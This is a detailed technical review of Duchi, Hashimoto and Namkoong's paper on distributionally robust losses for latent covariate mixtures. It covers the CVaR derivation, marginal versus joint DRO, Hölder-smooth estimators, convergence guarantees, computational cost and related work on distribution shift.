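# Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures: Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong on protecting unidentified subgroups

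## What does it mean to protect a group that nobody has identified?

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2023), John Duchi, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Hongseok Namkoong propose a way to train prediction models so that no sufficiently large part of the population gets much worse predictions than the rest. The method works even if nobody has identified the groups or recorded who belongs to them.

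The setting is supervised learning, in which a model predicts a label, Y, from covariates, X. For a speech recognizer, X is a recording and Y is the words spoken; for a lender, X might be income and credit history, and Y whether the borrower repays. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher numbers for worse errors. Training sets the model's parameters, θ, usually by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which selects the θ with the lowest average loss over the training data.

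An average weights each group by its size. If a minority makes up 10% of the data, cutting the majority's loss by 0.1 improves the average as much as cutting the minority's loss by 0.9. When one model cannot suit both groups, ERM will mostly suit the majority, and the average loss will still look low. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, start from the same observation that a low average error over a dataset can hide uneven performance across its subsets. Speech recognition, for example, has high overall accuracy but high error rates for speakers with minority accents.

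If the data recorded group membership, the modeller could compute the loss for each group and train the model to minimize the largest. But data often lack this information. Many online services never ask users for demographic details, and it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection.

Sometimes a group is unidentified because the law forbids asking who belongs to it. The paper's example is lending in the United States. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, apart from a few exceptions such as a self-test of the creditor's own compliance. But the same section requires creditors to request monitoring information for loans secured by the applicant's home, and lenders covered by a separate part of the regulation must generally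 collect the race, ethnicity and sex of small-business owners. Credit cards and car loans are therefore better examples than mortgages, since a mortgage lender has much of the data assumed to be missing.

### Two forerunners and a long road to print

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong had already worked on the problem in two other teams. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that coexists with a high loss for some group. The paper also studied how this disparity can reinforce itself when badly served users leave, so that the next round of training data contains fewer of them and the retrained model serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ERM one had almost vanished from the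 data.

Their remedy was distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains the model against the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of the observed one. They considered every reweighting of the data within a certain chi-square distance, which measures how uneven the weights are, and showed that a large enough distance covers every group above a given size. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed the statistical theory for a wider family of such sets. The later objective builds directly on one of their examples, a set for which the worst-case loss is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size.

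In both earlier papers, the reweighting may depend on the label as well as the covariates. "Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures" allows it to depend only on the covariates, and most of the paper's distinctive features follow from that change.

The paper circulated in 2019, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and came out in *Operations Research* in 2023 (volume 71, issue 2, pages 649–664). Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's early draft, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, contained the core of the method and experiments on lexical similarity and on predicting reoffending. The published abstract also lists an experiment on wine quality.

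### From hidden groups to a worst-case average

The formal starting point is a mixture. Write P_X for the distribution of covariates in the whole population, and suppose that it splits into two components:

P_X = αQ₀ + (1 − α)Q₁

Here Q₀ is the subpopulation of concern, α is its share, and Q₁ is everybody else. The modeller knows none of the three, but chooses a minimum share, α₀, and assumes that α is at least that large. Any Q₀ that could appear in such a split counts as a subpopulation. It could be everyone over seventy, or a blend that matches no standard demographic category, such as half of the rural applicants plus a tenth of the urban ones.

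The quantity to minimize is the worst-case risk over all of these candidates:

R(θ) = sup over Q₀ of E[ r(X) ], with X drawn from Q₀

where r(x) = E[loss | X = x] is the conditional risk, the expected loss at given covariates, averaged over the labels that such a case could have. ("Sup" is the supremum, in effect the maximum.)

This definition assumes that the distribution of Y given X is the same in every subpopulation. Groups may differ in their distribution of X, but two cases with the same X have the same conditional risk whichever group they come from. This is reasonable when annotators label cases by looking only at X. It is much less reasonable for reoffending, where unrecorded income or neighbourhood may affect the outcome. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong address violations of the assumption separately.

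A modeller may want protection against shifts in only part of X, such as location. Duchi and colleagues handle this case by making location the new X and grouping the remaining covariates with Y, as part of what varies at random within a location.

The supremum over unknown distributions reduces to a one-line formula. The first step is to describe a subpopulation by weights. Let w(x) be the density of Q₀ relative to P_X, so that w(x) = 3 means that cases like x are three times as common in the subpopulation as in the population. Since αQ₀ is only a part of P_X, w(x) is at most 1/α, and therefore at most 1/α₀. The weights also average to 1. Any weights between 0 and 1/α₀ that average to 1 also define a valid subpopulation, because what remains after removing it is still a proper distribution. The worst-case risk is therefore the largest value of E[w(X) r(X)] over all such weights.

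The maximum comes from giving the full weight 1/α₀ to the cases with the highest conditional risk until the weight runs out, after a share α₀ of the population. The result is the average conditional risk among that worst-served share. In finance, this kind of tail average is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

The last step removes the sorting. Take any number η. Because the weights average to 1,

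E[w r] = η + E[w (r − η)] ≤ η + (1/α₀) E[(r − η)₊]

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The inequality holds because the weights are at most 1/α₀ and negative terms can only lower the sum. It becomes an equality for the worst-case weights when η sits at the cut-off between the worst α₀ of cases and the others. Minimizing over η therefore gives the exact answer:

R(θ) = inf over η of { (1/α₀) E[ (E[loss | X] − η)₊ ] + η }

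Suppose, for example, that four kinds of case are equally common, with conditional risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and that α₀ is 40%. The worst 40% consists of all the cases at 0.9 and three fifths of those at 0.4, so its average risk is 0.7125. With η = 0.4, the formula gives the same value, 2.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7125. The average risk over all cases is 0.4.

When the loss is convex in θ, the whole expression is jointly convex in θ and η, so training becomes a single minimization rather than a minimization against an adversary. A smaller α₀ makes the objective more cautious. At α₀ = 1 it is the ordinary average loss, and as α₀ shrinks it approaches the highest conditional risk for any kind of case.

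### Reweighting by covariates or by observed loss

Because the weights depend only on the covariates, Duchi and colleagues call their approach marginal DRO. Joint DRO lets the adversary choose cases by X and Y together. The same derivation then goes through with the observed loss in place of the conditional risk:

inf over η of { (1/α₀) E[ (loss − η)₊ ] + η }

The two formulas differ only in whether the averaging over labels happens before or after taking the positive part. Averaging first never makes the result larger, so the joint value is always at least as large as the marginal one. Joint DRO is therefore a valid upper bound on the loss of every hidden group, and minimizing it gives a guarantee. But the bound can be loose, because the worst α₀ of observed losses includes cases where a noisy label happened to land far from a sensible prediction. Joint DRO shifts the model towards these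 cases even though they don't form a group that anyone could describe by its covariates.

With some losses, joint DRO has a worse problem than looseness. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) examined joint DRO for classification under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They proved that, for a broad family of reweighting sets, the worst-case risk rises and falls with the ordinary error rate as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. The same classifier then minimizes both, so joint DRO adds no robustness.

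Because every mistake has the same loss, the worst-case distribution in the CVaR version of joint DRO puts as much weight as it can on the mistakes, wherever they fall. The worst-case risk is therefore the error rate divided by α₀, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose α₀ is 15% and there are two classifiers. The first errs 40% of the time on every kind of case within one group that makes up 15% of the population, and never elsewhere, so its overall error rate is 6%. The second errs 9% of the time on every kind of case. Joint DRO gives the first a worst-case risk of 0.40 and the second 0.60, so it favors the first. Marginal DRO gives them 0.40 and 0.09, so it favors the second, which is surely what someone worried about hidden groups would want.

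In practice, classifiers train on smoother substitutes for zero-one loss, and the result of Hu and colleagues is weaker there. They show that a solution of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. Their proof that the decision boundary stays the same assumes an unrestricted class of models and perfect knowledge of the distribution. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, they grant that the steeper loss may bring real robustness, though with extreme sensitivity to outliers.

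Marginal DRO avoids the zero-one problem only where labels are uncertain given X. If X completely determines Y, the conditional risk of a case is its observed loss, so the two objectives coincide and the problem returns. The estimator that Duchi and colleagues use lessens the problem by limiting how sharply the weights can change between similar cases.

### A line through two groups

The paper illustrates the difference with a toy regression. X is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in a left-hand group, which makes up 15% of the data, and between 0 and 1 in a right-hand group, which makes up the other 85%. Y equals |X| exactly in the left-hand group and |X| plus standard normal noise in the right-hand group. The model predicts θX, a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error.

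No such line fits both groups, since the left group needs a slope of −1 and the right group needs a slope of 1. The example depends on this conflict. Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust and ordinary solutions are the same under squared loss when a linear model is correctly specified and the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

For each slope the conditional risk has a closed form. On the left it is (1 + θ)|X|, for slopes above −1. On the right it is the mean absolute value of a normal variable centred at (1 − θ)X. Duchi and colleagues plot the resulting curves without printing most of the values, but the values follow from their recipe for the data:

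| Slope θ | Average loss | Left group | Right group | Worst 15%, marginal | Worst 15%, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.92 |

Moving the slope from 1 (first row) to 0.4 (last row) leaves the average almost unchanged and cuts the marginal worst-case loss from 1.16 to 1.00, close to the lowest value any slope achieves. The joint worst-case loss rises from 1.89 to 1.92, so the joint objective ranks the slope of 1 as better. At that slope, about three quarters of the cases in the joint objective's worst 15% come from the right-hand group, and they are there because of large noise. At 0.4, all of them come from that group. The joint calculation then no longer includes the left-hand group, even though no choice of line can reduce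 the noise on the right.

The recipe does not quite support the paper's description of the example, however. The paper gives θ = 1 as the ERM solution. The right-hand group's loss is at its minimum there, so lowering the slope slightly barely raises it, while the left-hand group's loss falls at a steady rate. The average loss must therefore fall as the slope drops below 1, and it reaches its minimum near θ = 0.66, though a small sample could give a different result. The paper also places the best uniform performance near θ = 0, with similar losses for the two groups. By the formula, the two groups' losses at θ = 0 are 0.50 and 0.92, and the marginal worst-case loss is 1.11. The two groups' losses are equal near θ = 0.63.

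The corrected slope makes the example less dramatic. ERM does about as well on the left-hand group as on the right-hand one (0.83 against 0.81), and marginal DRO improves the worst 15% only from 1.04 to 1.00. At the ERM slope, that 15% consists of the outer half of the left-hand group, where the line is furthest from the data, and an equal number of cases from the far right. The objective protects whichever sufficiently large set of cases fares worst under the current model, which may not be the group the modeller had in mind.

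The correction slightly strengthens the case against joint DRO. The joint objective is lowest near θ = 0.73, which is further from the marginal optimum than the ERM slope is. At that value, the worst-served 15% have a loss of 1.06, slightly higher than under ERM, which makes no attempt at robustness.

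## How can the method work with only one label per case?

The marginal DRO formula uses the conditional risk of every case, but ordinary data don't include it. Each case has one label and therefore one loss, which depends partly on the conditional risk and partly on how that label turned out. Replacing the conditional risk with the observed loss would bring back joint DRO.

### Collecting more labels

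The direct remedy is to collect replicates, which are several independent labels for the same X. Duchi and colleagues analyze an estimator that takes n cases with m labels each, averages the m losses of each case, and puts these averages into the formula:

min over η of { (1/(α₀n)) Σᵢ (average loss of case i − η)₊ + η }

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and M. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate then differs from the true worst-case risk by at most

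C (M/α₀) √( (1 + log(1/γ)) / min(m, n) )

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Because of the minimum, this bound is no better for ten thousand cases with ten labels each than for ten cases with ten labels each. When m and n are equal, halving the bound takes four times as many cases and four times as many labels per case, or sixteen times as many labels in total.

The number of labels per case matters because an average over a few labels is noisy, and taking the positive part turns that noise into an upward bias. An average too far above η adds to the total, while one too far below counts as zero and doesn't offset it. With one label per case (m = 1), the estimator is joint DRO, and the bias shrinks as m grows.

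Replicates are practical when people supply the labels, since several annotators can rate the same sentence or picture. They are usually impossible when X describes a particular person. A borrower repays a given loan or defaults on it, and nobody can rerun the loan to observe another outcome. Duchi and colleagues compare this problem to estimating the effect of a treatment on one individual. They call the replicate estimator a gold standard that is probably hard to reach in practice, and use it mainly to tune and test models trained in another way.

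### Searching over weights

Their main method never estimates the conditional risk. It starts from an identity, in which r(X) is again the conditional risk:

E[ (r(X) − η)₊ ] = sup over h of E[ h(X) (loss − η) ], with h(x) between 0 and 1

The best h equals 1 wherever the conditional risk exceeds η and 0 everywhere else, which gives the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains only the observed loss. The substitution works because h depends on X alone. All cases with the same X get the same weight whatever their labels, so high and low losses at that X average out. (Apart from a factor of α₀, h plays the same role as the weights w that described a subpopulation earlier.)

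The identity alone doesn't solve the problem in a finite sample. If no two cases have exactly the same X, a function of X can single out any individual case. The best h then gives weight 1 to every case whose observed loss exceeds η, so the result is joint DRO again. The adversary must therefore also give similar weights to similar cases. Emphasizing a case whose label happened to produce a high loss then means also emphasizing similar cases with lower losses.

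Duchi and colleagues tried three families of weight functions:

| Family | Rule for the weights | Resulting value, with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel functions | Between 0 and 1, built from smooth bumps centred on the data points, with a limit on the function's overall size and roughness | At most the true worst-case risk |
| Bounded Hölder functions | Between 0 and 1, with a limit on how much the weights of two cases may differ, given their distance | At most the true worst-case risk |
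| L^p-bounded Hölder functions | The same limit on differences, but a limit on the average of h^q instead of a cap of 1 on each weight | At least the true worst-case risk, if the conditional risk is smooth and the limit on differences is loose enough |

In the Hölder families, the weights of two cases can differ by at most (L × distance)^(p−1), where L is the smoothness constant and p is between 1 and 2. The exponent q equals p/(p − 1). The paper's experiments mostly use p = 2, so q is also 2 and the maximum difference is L times the distance.

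With weights capped at 1, requiring them to be smooth can only lower the maximum, so the result may understate the risk of some group. Bounded Hölder functions still give a valid bound for groups whose density, relative to the population, changes gradually with X. A group that becomes steadily more common with age can meet this condition, but a group defined as everyone over seventy cannot, because its relative density jumps at that age.

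The L^p family avoids this difficulty. At p = 2 and without the smoothness restriction, its maximum is √E[(r(X) − η)₊²], which is never smaller than E[(r(X) − η)₊]. Adding the restriction does not necessarily lower this maximum, because the best weights are proportional to (r(x) − η)₊. They rise gradually with the conditional risk, so they are smooth whenever it is. The best weights for the exact objective generally jump from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, which a smooth function can only approximate.

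### The simulation that decided the choice

Duchi and colleagues write that theory gave them little guidance on which family would work best, so they ran a simulation. They took the toy regression with its 15% left-hand group and added covariates that have no effect on the label. For each trained model, they measured the excess risk, which is its worst-case risk minus the lowest possible worst-case risk. They searched over four orders of magnitude for each method's settings and tried three types of kernel. The type of kernel made no qualitative difference.

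In one test, they fixed the sample at 5,000 cases and α₀ at 0.15, and raised the number of covariates from 2 to 50. The kernel method worsened least, but both Hölder methods performed better overall. In another test, with one covariate and a growing sample, both Hölder methods reached negligible excess risk, while the kernel method still did badly with large samples.

The two Hölder methods gave different results only when the group size assumed in training was wrong. When Duchi and colleagues trained models with α₀ = 0.15 and scored them on the worst 5% of the population, only the L^p method still gave reasonable models. They consider this mismatch realistic because a modeller rarely knows the size of the smallest group that matters. A later simulation gave a similar result. They trained with α₀ = 0.3 and again scored on the worst 5%, with 1, 10 and 50 covariates, and p = 2 did better than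 the bounded Hölder method, which they label p = 1.

The two simulations are weak evidence for preferring one family over the other. Both use the same artificial data, and both favor cautious methods because the test measures performance on a smaller group than the training objective does. Neither includes a bounded Hölder model trained with α₀ = 0.05, which would be the natural comparison. The L^p method may have performed better simply because it is more cautious at the same α₀.

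### What p = 2 changes

It is certainly more cautious. At p = 2, the population version of the objective is

inf over η ≥ 0 of { (1/α₀) √E[ (r(X) − η)₊² ] + η }

Suppose a group with share s of the population has a conditional risk of 1 and everyone else has a risk of 0. The exact worst-case risk is min(1, s/α₀), because a group smaller than the minimum size α₀ has to be combined with zero-risk cases to reach that size. The p = 2 version gives min(1, √s/α₀). With s = 0.05 and α₀ = 0.15, the exact value is 0.33 and the p = 2 value is 1. With s = 0.01, the exact value is 0.07 and the p = 2 value is still 0.67.

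The extra protection comes from a looser limit on the weights w. The exact objective caps every weight at 1/α₀, whereas the p = 2 version caps only their mean square, at 1/α₀². To concentrate entirely on a group of share s, the adversary must give each member a weight of 1/s and everyone else zero, which makes the mean square 1/s. It can therefore concentrate on any group with a share of at least α₀². Setting α₀ to 15% fully protects groups as small as 2.25%, and setting it to 30% fully protects groups as small as 9%.

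So α₀ is no longer the size of the smallest group that the training objective fully protects, and the extra caution has a drawback. In the earlier example with four equally common kinds of case and α₀ at 40%, the exact worst-case risk was 0.7125. The p = 2 value is 0.9, the risk of the worst quarter alone. Improving predictions for the second-worst kind of case would lower the exact value but not the p = 2 value.

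Duchi and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two versions can differ at a given η, and say the gap has had little effect in their experience. The example with risks of 1 and 0 reaches that limit when η is 0. For the same average excess over η, the gap is smaller when risks vary more gradually.

### Moving loss between similar cases

As with the exact objective, duality replaces the adversary's maximization, here over h, with a minimization, so training is again a single problem. At p = 2, the quantity to minimize for given θ and η is

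√( (1/n) Σᵢ (lossᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η)₊² ) + (L/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ

The full estimator divides this by α₀, adds η and minimizes over θ, η and B together. As before, the whole problem is convex if the loss is convex. ε comes from the theory, where it also sets a minimum value for the expression above. In the experiments, Duchi and colleagues treat L/ε as a single setting and usually choose it with held-out data.

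B is an n × n matrix of non-negative numbers, which Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong interpret as a transport plan. The entry Bᵢⱼ is the amount of loss moved from case i to case j, which leaves the total unchanged. Each unit moved adds a penalty of L/ε times the distance between the two cases. Because the first term squares the losses, a few large ones raise it more than many moderate ones with the same total. The minimization therefore spreads loss out wherever the penalty for moving it is small enough.

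Take a sample of just two cases, with losses of 10 and 0, and hold η at 0. The solution depends only on the distance between the cases multiplied by L/ε:

| Distance × L/ε | Losses after moving | Value, including the cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 and 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 7.9 and 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 1.42 or more | 10.0 and 0.0 | 7.1 |

If the two cases have identical covariates, moving loss between them incurs no penalty, and each ends up with a loss of 5. The replicate estimator would use the same average if these were two labels for one X. B extends this averaging to cases that are merely similar, where moving loss does incur a penalty.

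This is how the estimator distinguishes a badly served group from cases that have high losses by chance. On the right-hand side of the toy regression, cases with large and small noise are close together, so their losses even out over short distances. On the left there is no noise, and neighbouring cases have nearly equal losses. The highest losses there can only be offset by lower losses further away, and the penalty for distance keeps the objective high.

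The calculation depends on how the modeller measures distance between cases. Recording income in cents instead of dollars multiplies every income difference by 100, so two applicants who used to count as similar may no longer share any loss. The averaging can also hide a badly served group if similar covariates do not imply similar risk.

At its extremes, the smoothness constant L turns marginal DRO into the two methods it competes with. When L is 0, loss moves freely over any distance, so every case ends up with the overall average and the method becomes ERM. When L is infinite, no loss moves and the method becomes the p = 2 form of joint DRO. The paper doesn't discuss one exception, which is that cases with exactly the same X can exchange loss without penalty however large L is. In data with many duplicates, such as records of a few yes-or-no answers, raising L leads to the replicate estimator's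 averages instead of joint DRO.

The printed formula needs correcting for values of p other than 2 because it has an extra factor of p − 1 inside the root. The paper's earlier identity for the L^p norm has no such factor. The error comes from a step in the appendix that has 1/q where the algebra gives 1/p. At p = 2 the factor equals 1 and has no effect, but at p = 1.5 it would shrink the first term by 37% and make the objective less cautious than intended.

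### The cost of comparing every pair

B has an entry for every pair of cases, so its size grows with the square of the sample size. Ten thousand cases require a hundred million entries.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) make computation a central objection to the method, which Namkoong helped design. They write that training requires solving a convex program with n² variables at each gradient step, which often takes too much computation to be practical. Duchi and colleagues describe updating θ, η and B together by gradient descent, which avoids solving a separate program at each step, but every update still involves all n² variables.

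Li and colleagues also argue that the approach does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data. When a network fits nearly every training label, there is almost no loss to redistribute among cases, and a group that will do badly on new data may have low loss in training.

Their own solution to the one-label problem is to fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from a chosen set of attributes. They fit it on one part of the data and use its predictions as conditional risks on the rest. They correct for its errors using the difference between observed and predicted losses among the cases with the highest predicted losses. Any standard regression method can serve as the second model, so the procedure can handle large datasets and complex models. But the procedure only evaluates a finished model. During training, the losses change with every update, so the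 second model would need constant refitting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, address the computing problem with an open-source Python library, which Namkoong also co-wrote. Their accelerated version of marginal DRO cuts the running time from 40.82 seconds to 0.14 seconds with 1,000 samples, and from more than 7,200 seconds to 2.68 seconds with 10,000.

Part of the gain comes from vectorization, which gives the solver all its constraints in one batch instead of building them one at a time, without changing the mathematical problem. The rest comes from solving an approximate version of the problem. Liu and colleagues replace the matrix B with its row and column sums, so the program tracks how much loss leaves each case and how much arrives, but not where it goes. They also keep only the distances between nearest neighbours. The number of variables then grows in proportion to n instead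 of n².

The approximation removes the feature that made B useful, which is that the penalty for moving loss grows with distance. In the approximate version, the penalty depends on how close the sending and receiving cases are to their own neighbours, not on the distance between the two. Loss can therefore move from one dense cluster to another on the far side of the data with little penalty. A badly served group in a dense cluster could lose much of its weight in the objective this way.

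The printed formulas also omit the condition that the loss removed must equal the loss added. Without it, two identical cases with losses of 10 and 0 could both end up at 0, though the software may impose the condition separately. Liu and colleagues describe the library's solutions as near-exact, but for marginal DRO they report only run times. Someone who needs the original method's protection should first compare the two versions on a sample small enough to solve with both.

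## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

Even an exact solution of the training problem depends on the sample. The main guarantee, Theorem 2 of Duchi and colleagues, limits how badly the trained model can do on any subpopulation of at least the minimum size. It requires that:

- every loss lies between 0 and M;
- for every model under consideration, the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two points (x, y), and the conditional risk by at most L times the distance between two values of x (a condition called Lipschitz continuity);
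- covariates and labels lie in a bounded region, with a combined width of at most R;
- there are at least two covariates (d > 1), and p is between 1 and 2.

Then, with high probability,

worst-case risk of the trained model ≤ R*ₚ + ε^(q−1)/α₀ + 2B_ε t/α₀

R*ₚ is the lowest value that any model achieves on the population version of the L^p objective. B_ε depends on ε, L, M and R. The margin t can be any positive number, but for t below 1 the bound fails with probability at most c₁ exp(−c₂ n t^((d+1)/(p−1))), where c₁ and c₂ are constants. To keep this probability fixed as the sample grows, t can shrink no faster than n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)).

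The paper's own toy regression does not satisfy the assumptions. Its normal noise is unbounded, and the noise starts abruptly at X = 0, so the conditional risk there jumps from 0 to 0.80 for any slope. Zero-one loss also violates the smoothness condition, because it jumps when a prediction changes. L is unknown in practice, and tuning L/ε on held-out data may produce a lower value than the theorem requires.

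### Why the error shrinks so slowly

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. At p = 2, this is the largest gap between the sample average and the population average of any function whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between them. The product of the adversary's smooth weights and a smooth loss is such a function, up to a constant, so the Wasserstein distance bounds the error for all these weights at once.

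A smooth function's sample average can still differ from its population average, because the function can vary in the gaps between data points. One example is the function that gives each point's distance to the nearest case in the sample. Its sample average is zero, while its population average is the typical distance from a new case to the sample. With d covariates and a label, that distance falls only as n^(−1/(d+1)). For p below 2, the weights may change more sharply over short distances, which slows the rate further.

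At p = 2 with ten covariates, halving the error term takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data. ERM and joint DRO require at most four times as much, because their errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

The term ε^(q−1)/α₀ doesn't shrink as the sample grows. At p = 2 it equals ε/α₀, so with ε = 0.1 and α₀ = 0.15 it adds 0.67. It arises because the estimator sets a minimum value for the excess of conditional risk over η. If the best model's excess is at least ε, the minimum has no effect and the term drops out. The term therefore matters when the best model serves everyone almost equally well, which is the outcome the method is meant to produce.

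Nobody knows the best model's excess beforehand, so the safe choice is to reduce ε as the sample grows. But at p = 2 the largest part of B_ε is 2RML²/ε², so cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that part by 100. Choosing ε to best balance the two terms gives an overall rate of n^(−1/(3(d+1))). When Duchi and colleagues summarize the theorem, they give the faster rate and don't mention the leftover term.

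| Covariates | p = 2, ε fixed | p = 1.5, ε fixed | p = 2, ε shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 10 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times | 8.6 billion times |

The table shows how much more data is needed to halve the error. The two columns with ε fixed omit the term that doesn't shrink.

Even with unlimited data, the theorem compares the trained model with R*ₚ, the lowest value of an upper bound on the worst-case risk, not the lowest worst-case risk itself. Minimizing the bound can select a different model than minimizing the worst-case risk. In the earlier example with four equally common kinds of case, the model has a worst-case risk of 0.7125 and a p = 2 value of 0.9. A second model with a conditional risk of 0.8 for everyone has 0.8 on both measures. Minimizing the p = 2 value would select the second model, although its worst-case risk is higher and its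 average risk is twice as high. Values of p closer to 1 reduce this mismatch but need much more data.

### A faster guarantee in one direction

A second result, Proposition 3, limits only how far the estimate can fall below the true value. At p = 2, write A for √E[(r(X) − η)₊²], the quantity that the estimator approximates, and Â for the estimate. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − 2γ,

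A ≤ max{ ε, (1 + τ)Â + (c₁M²/ε) √(log(1/γ)/n) }

where τ = (c₂M²/ε²) √(log(1/γ)/n).

Proving that the estimate is not much too low is easier because it involves only one weight function for each η, the one that is best for the population. If that function does about as well in the sample, the estimate cannot be much too low. Proving that the estimate is not much too high would require checking every smooth function that might do better in the sample than in the population because of gaps in the data.

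Reducing ε lowers the first term in the bound and raises the last. The two terms balance when ε is about n^(−1/4), which gives an error of the same order. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, regardless of the number of covariates.

The printed formula doesn't give this rate, because τ stays constant when ε is n^(−1/4), but a short extra step fixes this. If Â is at least A, there is nothing to prove. If Â is below A, the proof's intermediate bounds show that the multiplier adds at most a constant times n^(−1/4). The proposition also covers only a model chosen independently of the data. Duchi and colleagues write that a version for all models at once has a similar proof, which they omit.

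Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong conjecture that this one-sided result explains why marginal DRO does well in practice with many covariates, despite the slow rate in Theorem 2. An estimate that is rarely too low protects against models that look safe but aren't. But joint DRO also gives an upper bound, with a smaller sampling error, so the conjecture cannot explain why marginal DRO would do better than it.

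The choice of ε creates another problem when there are more than four continuous covariates. It makes L/ε, the penalty for moving loss over one unit of distance, grow as n^(1/4), while the distance between neighbouring cases shrinks only as n^(−1/d). The penalty for moving loss even to the nearest neighbour therefore grows with the sample. Eventually almost no loss moves, and the estimator turns into joint DRO.

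### When hidden variables affect the label

So far, two cases with the same X have had the same conditional risk whichever group they belong to. Duchi and colleagues relax this assumption by adding an unrecorded variable C, such as income in a model of reoffending. They call the data at most δ-confounded if knowing C would never change the conditional risk by more than δ:

| E[loss | X] − E[loss | X, C] | ≤ δ

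The adversary may now choose subpopulations by X and C together. The average risk of any such group differs from the group's average of r(X) by at most δ, so the new worst-case risk is at most δ above the marginal one. A model that minimizes the marginal worst-case risk therefore has a worst-case risk within δ of the best possible, even with hidden variables.

For larger values, they give the adversary weights of the form h(X) + f(X, C), where h is smooth and f can vary freely within a limit set by δ. At p = 2, this changes the penalty for moving one unit of loss from case i to case j from L‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖/ε to

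(L‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ + 2δ)/ε

The added term is a constant that applies even between cases with identical covariates, since they may differ in C. Two such cases with losses of 10 and 0 previously ended up with 5 each. If 2δ/ε is 1, they end up with 7.9 and 2.1. Setting δ = 0 gives marginal DRO, and a large enough δ stops all transfers, which gives joint DRO. The estimator has a one-sided guarantee like the one in Proposition 3, but no counterpart to Theorem 2.

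The modeller cannot determine δ from data on X and Y. Suppose that 20% of borrowers with the same recorded X default, and that a model predicts repayment for all of them. Their conditional risk under zero-one loss is 0.2. If each borrower has the same 20% chance of defaulting, δ is 0. If some unrecorded fact C fully determines who defaults, the conditional risk given X and C is 1 for a fifth of them and 0 for the rest, so δ is 0.8. The records of X and Y are the same in both cases, so the modeller has to take δ from outside knowledge or try several values, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong do in a simulation.

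### How often the relation between X and Y changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Namkoong, studied this question in tabular data, such as census and traffic records, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained models in one place, tested them in another, and split each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the covariates and a part due to changes in the distribution of Y given X. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places or periods. Changes in Y given X accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.

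The likely cause is missing variables. An income classifier trained in California had 81.7% accuracy there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the drop came from a change in the distribution of Y given X. Adding a variable for the ability to speak English reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, which reweighting the original covariates could not do.

These results are a serious warning for anyone who wants to use marginal DRO to prepare a model for use in another region. They are weaker evidence about groups within one population, which the method is mainly meant to protect. Liu and colleagues also compared the largest and smallest groups by sex and race in five common datasets, including COMPAS, which covers reoffending. A model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest as a model trained for that group, which suggests that the relation between X and Y was similar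 in both.

But that comparison used zero-one loss, which can hide differences in conditional risk. If people with the same X reoffend 60% of the time in one group and 80% in another, the best prediction is the same for both groups, but its conditional risk is 0.4 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

Liu and colleagues expect strong shifts in Y given X to be less common for images and text, because the input usually contains most of the information that determines the label.

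### Using unlabelled data from the target population

A modeller who knows where the model will be used can often collect covariates there, even without labels. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use such data to narrow the adversary's choices by requiring the worst-case distribution to be close to two reference distributions. One is the source distribution, which supplied the labelled data. The other combines the target's covariates with the source's distribution of Y given X.

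Suppose that 10% of the source population is rural, that unlabelled data show 30% in the target, and that Y given X is the same in both. We can measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The limit on divergence from the source must be at least 0.154 to include the target. A limit of 0.16 lets the adversary choose any rural share from 0 to about 30%. Adding a second limit of 0.02 on divergence from the target narrows this range to between 21% and 30%, so the model is no longer trained for an almost entirely urban population that will not occur in the target.

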